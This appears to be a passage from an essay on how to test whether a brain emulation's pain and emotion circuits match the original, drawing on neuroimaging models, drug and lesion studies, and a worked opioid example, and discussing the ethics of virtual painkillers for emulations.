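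A later model, in Kringelbach and colleagues' *Dynamic coupling of whole-brain neuronal and neurotransmitter systems* (2020), gives serotonin its own equations. Activity in the regions that produce serotonin changes its level, and serotonin changes the activity of other regions through the receptor map. The study used scans of 16 healthy people who received psilocybin or saline through a vein, according to Neuroscience News' *Neuronal and neurotransmitter systems dynamic coupling explains the effects of psilocybin*. It concluded that coupling in both directions is crucial for explaining the drug's effects. This is a step towards testing affective circuits, because a model that includes serotonin levels can be wrong about them.

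Newer models cover more receptors. *Multi-receptor whole-brain modeling reveals affinity-driven chemoarchitectural mechanism of virtual atomoxetine action* (Monge-Asensio, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) studies atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline and dopamine, in 24 volunteers who were each scanned once on the drug and once on a placebo. The model replaces the single receptor term with a sum over 14 noradrenaline and dopamine receptors, with their distributions estimated from gene expression, and adds a map of the balance between excitation and inhibition.

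The results are mixed. The drug made the volunteers' connectivity patterns more stable over time, and the model reproduced a change of about the right size. Software trained to tell the drug from the placebo in real scans could also do so in simulated ones. But across pairs of regions, the model's changes in average connectivity correlated with the real changes at only about 0.15 to 0.20, so the model explained about 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in the drug's effect. The fitted weights of individual receptors did not differ significantly between drug and placebo, which suggests that fitting a model to brain scans is a poor way to learn what any one receptor is doing.

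The atomoxetine model contains only cortex, so it leaves out the locus coeruleus. Monge-Asensio and colleagues cite recordings in which atomoxetine changed both the spontaneous firing of locus coeruleus neurons and their response to stimuli. An emulation should reproduce both those changes and the brain scans.

Average receptor maps are also a problem for emulating a particular person. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease* describes 30 models, each built for a different person, but all use the same average map of the serotonin 2A receptor.

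The biological data for testing an emulation are also unsettled. In *Psilocybin-induced default mode network hypoconnectivity is blunted in alcohol-dependent rats*, psilocybin strengthened the connections of the dorsal raphe nucleus and the hypothalamus with the cortex. An earlier study in mice could not show this for the raphe, perhaps because of the anaesthetic or the smaller brain. Because the two studies conflict, testers can't fail an emulation for disagreeing with one of them.

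### Deleting a system

Engineers could also delete a receptor or transmitter from an emulated animal and check whether it loses and keeps the same abilities as a living animal with the same deletion.

Monge-Asensio and colleagues did something similar to their cortical model, resetting the frontal regions to their placebo values and leaving the simulated drug acting everywhere else. The drug's stabilising effect on the whole brain disappeared, though average connectivity did not change. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen regions did not remove the stabilising effect. Nobody has done the matching experiment in a living brain, so the simulated one tests how the model works but not whether it is right.

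Opioid receptors in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex offer a good biological comparison. According to *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, injecting naloxone into the front part of this region stops injured rats from preferring a place where they had pain relief, even when the painkiller is not an opioid. The painkiller still reduces the rats' exaggerated response to touch. Destroying the neurons that carry these receptors has the same effect, but the rats still learn to prefer a place where they received cocaine.

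An accurate emulation of a rat should reproduce all three results. If its preference for the place of relief survived the deletion, its opioid receptors would not be working as they do in a rat. If the deletion removed its preference for the cocaine room as well as for the place of relief, the model would have tied relief too closely to reward in general. Matching all three would be strong evidence that this one circuit is accurate, because a model is unlikely to produce such a specific pattern by luck.

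For a whole transmitter system, the best comparison is an animal that lost it as an adult. Mice that can't release noradrenaline have lower anxiety but normal spatial memory, which is a fairly clear pattern to match. The serotonin experiments conflict too much on anxiety to give a clear pattern.

### Signals from the body

Zanichelli and colleagues outline an embodied emulation whose inputs include hormones, light and sound. Testers could vary the hormones and observe how the emulated hypothalamus and brainstem respond.

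Doctors can already test the feedback loop that controls cortisol. A patient takes a small dose of dexamethasone, a synthetic hormone that acts like cortisol, late in the evening. The pituitary gland responds as though the blood had plenty of cortisol, and by morning the patient's own cortisol is very low in most healthy people but still high in many people with severe depression. Someone who planned to be emulated could take the test before the scan, and the emulation's cortisol should fall by a similar amount when it takes the same test. If it didn't, the feedback loop would be missing or too weak, and the response to a minor stress might last for days. If it did, the loop would be working at the pituitary, but cortisol's effect on the amygdala would remain untested.

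Low blood glucose is a useful test because its effects come in a known order. As glucose falls from a normal level of about 5 millimoles per litre, the body releases adrenaline at roughly 3.8. Sweating, trembling, hunger and anxiety start at around 3, and thinking slows a little below that. An emulation that became confused before it became anxious would have a faulty warning response. One whose warning response started at 5 would be anxious for much of every day, but it might still score perfectly on a vocabulary test.

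Inflammation also lowers mood. Volunteers who receive a tiny dose of a bacterial toxin feel tired, withdrawn and low for a few hours. If the same immune signals had no effect on an emulation, its brain would be missing that input. If the low mood lasted for weeks, a mechanism that normally ends it would be missing. An emulation that matched the volunteers would provide only weak evidence that it responds accurately to other causes of low mood, such as grief.

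### A simulated opioid that fails

Suppose a woman agrees to have a series of hot pulses applied to her forearm before her scan, while researchers record her brain activity. On some runs she receives a low dose of remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid, and on others saline, without knowing which. The drug barely changes how hot the pulses feel to her, and she can still tell a 46 °C pulse from a 47 °C one. But she rates the pulses as half as unpleasant, and the activity in her anterior cingulate cortex that tracks those ratings also halves.

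Something similar happens with breathlessness. *Opioid suppression of conditioned anticipatory brain responses to breathlessness* found that remifentanil made breathlessness less unpleasant but no less intense. The drug also suppressed activity in the amygdala and hippocampus while people anticipated breathlessness, and those with more suppression had more relief.

The woman's emulation then gets the same pulses and a simulated dose of the drug. It tells 46 °C from 47 °C as well as she did, so it passes the perceptual part of the test. But the emulated version of the activity that tracked unpleasantness in her brain does not change.

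The toy model of pain shows why this matters even for an emulation that never takes drugs. In that model the affective state was k·s, the brain's responsiveness times the aversive input. Opioids lower k. A simple way to write this is

k = k₀ / (1 + g·o),

where o is the amount of opioid, from a drug or from the brain itself, g is how well the receptors work, and k₀ is the value without any opioid. Let k₀ be 1 in both systems. Let g be 1 in the woman and 0 in the emulation, whose opioid receptors do nothing. These numbers are invented.

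| Situation | Opioid level, o | Woman's k | Emulation's k |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After remifentanil | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expecting relief from a placebo, or just after an injury | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expecting relief, with naloxone blocking the receptors | 1, but blocked | 1 | 1 |

At rest, the woman and the emulation match exactly. The failed drug test shows that the emulation also lacks the pain relief her own brain would provide, so an injury would hurt it twice as much as it would hurt her. Naloxone confirms this because it raises her k from 0.5 to 1 and leaves the emulation's unchanged. Giving naloxone at rest would be less useful, since blocking opioid receptors in a comfortable person often changes pain very little.

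The testers would still have to find the fault. They could raise the dose in case the simulated drug was too weak, then apply it to one region at a time. Waung, Maanum and colleagues (2022) found in *A diencephalic circuit in rats for opioid analgesia but not positive reinforcement* that opioids acting in the lateral habenula, a small structure beneath the cortex, also relieve signs of pain in rats. The fault might therefore be in the habenula or the periaqueductal grey, and the cingulate might be accurate.

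They would also have to choose the reference carefully. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways*, recorded from awake rats in two regions that handle the sensory side of pain and two that handle its emotional side. A dose of 5 milligrams of morphine per kilogram reduced the response to painful heat in all four. An emulated rat whose sensory regions were unaffected by that dose would fail the test, although the same result might be right at a lower dose. The emulation also shouldn't know when it has received the drug, because someone who expects morphine to help may report that it did.

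### Virtual painkillers

In a 2014 rule quoted by BioEdge, Sandberg proposed that people assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, testers should treat the hot pulses as a painful experiment on a being that may feel them. They would need a human emulation's consent, and they should start with the mildest stimuli, since nobody would yet know whether its pain was excessive. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom people would have a duty to care for.

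Direct tests of an emulation's affective circuits can help show whether it feels more pain than its original would. The rule can't show this, though it is a good default for deciding whether an emulation matters.

His other proposal, to give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems, depends even more directly on accurate pain circuits. A virtual opioid works through the emulation's own opioid receptors. In the worked example those receptors do nothing, so the emulation that most needed a painkiller would get no benefit. The experimenter might then continue a painful procedure, believing the animal was comfortable.

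A team that copies a brain from a scan can reproduce a pain system without knowing where it is or how it works, which is much of the appeal of emulation. This weakens an optimistic argument in an article carried by MacSurfer, that anyone skilled enough to build a digital brain that can suffer should also be able to switch off its pain centres. The argument would hold for a brain that somebody had designed.

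Leaving out the pain system carries the same risk. An engineer who thought pain arises in the insula and anterior cingulate might delete them, but Roger still felt pain after losing nearly all of both regions.

A safer method is to control s instead of k. If an emulation receives no painful input, k·s is zero however inaccurate k is. This would not help with pain that a faulty circuit generates by itself. The surest remedy for that is to pause the program. Virtual painkillers could be useful, but only after tests with weak stimuli show that they reduce the emulation's unpleasantness-related activity as much as real painkillers reduce the animal's.

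### Matching circuits and feeling

The main objection to these tests is that an emulation could pass them all and feel nothing, which would happen if the biological theory of consciousness were true. Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and "no easy way to prove it". He thinks asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain would start to provide philosophically relevant information.

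Recordings and drug tests can't show whether an emulation feels anything, but they can measure affective fidelity, which matters even to someone who doesn't know whether software can feel. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an emulation can feel and a 40 per cent chance that its pain circuits respond much too strongly. If the two are independent, the chance that it is suffering excess pain is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If direct tests cut the second figure to 5 per cent, that chance falls to 2.5 per cent, with no change in her view about consciousness.

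The tests also make the emulation's answers to Sandberg's questions better evidence. A report of comfort is less likely to be a leftover habit of speech if the affective circuits behave as the original's did, a hidden painkiller acting on those circuits changes the report, and a blocker reverses the change.
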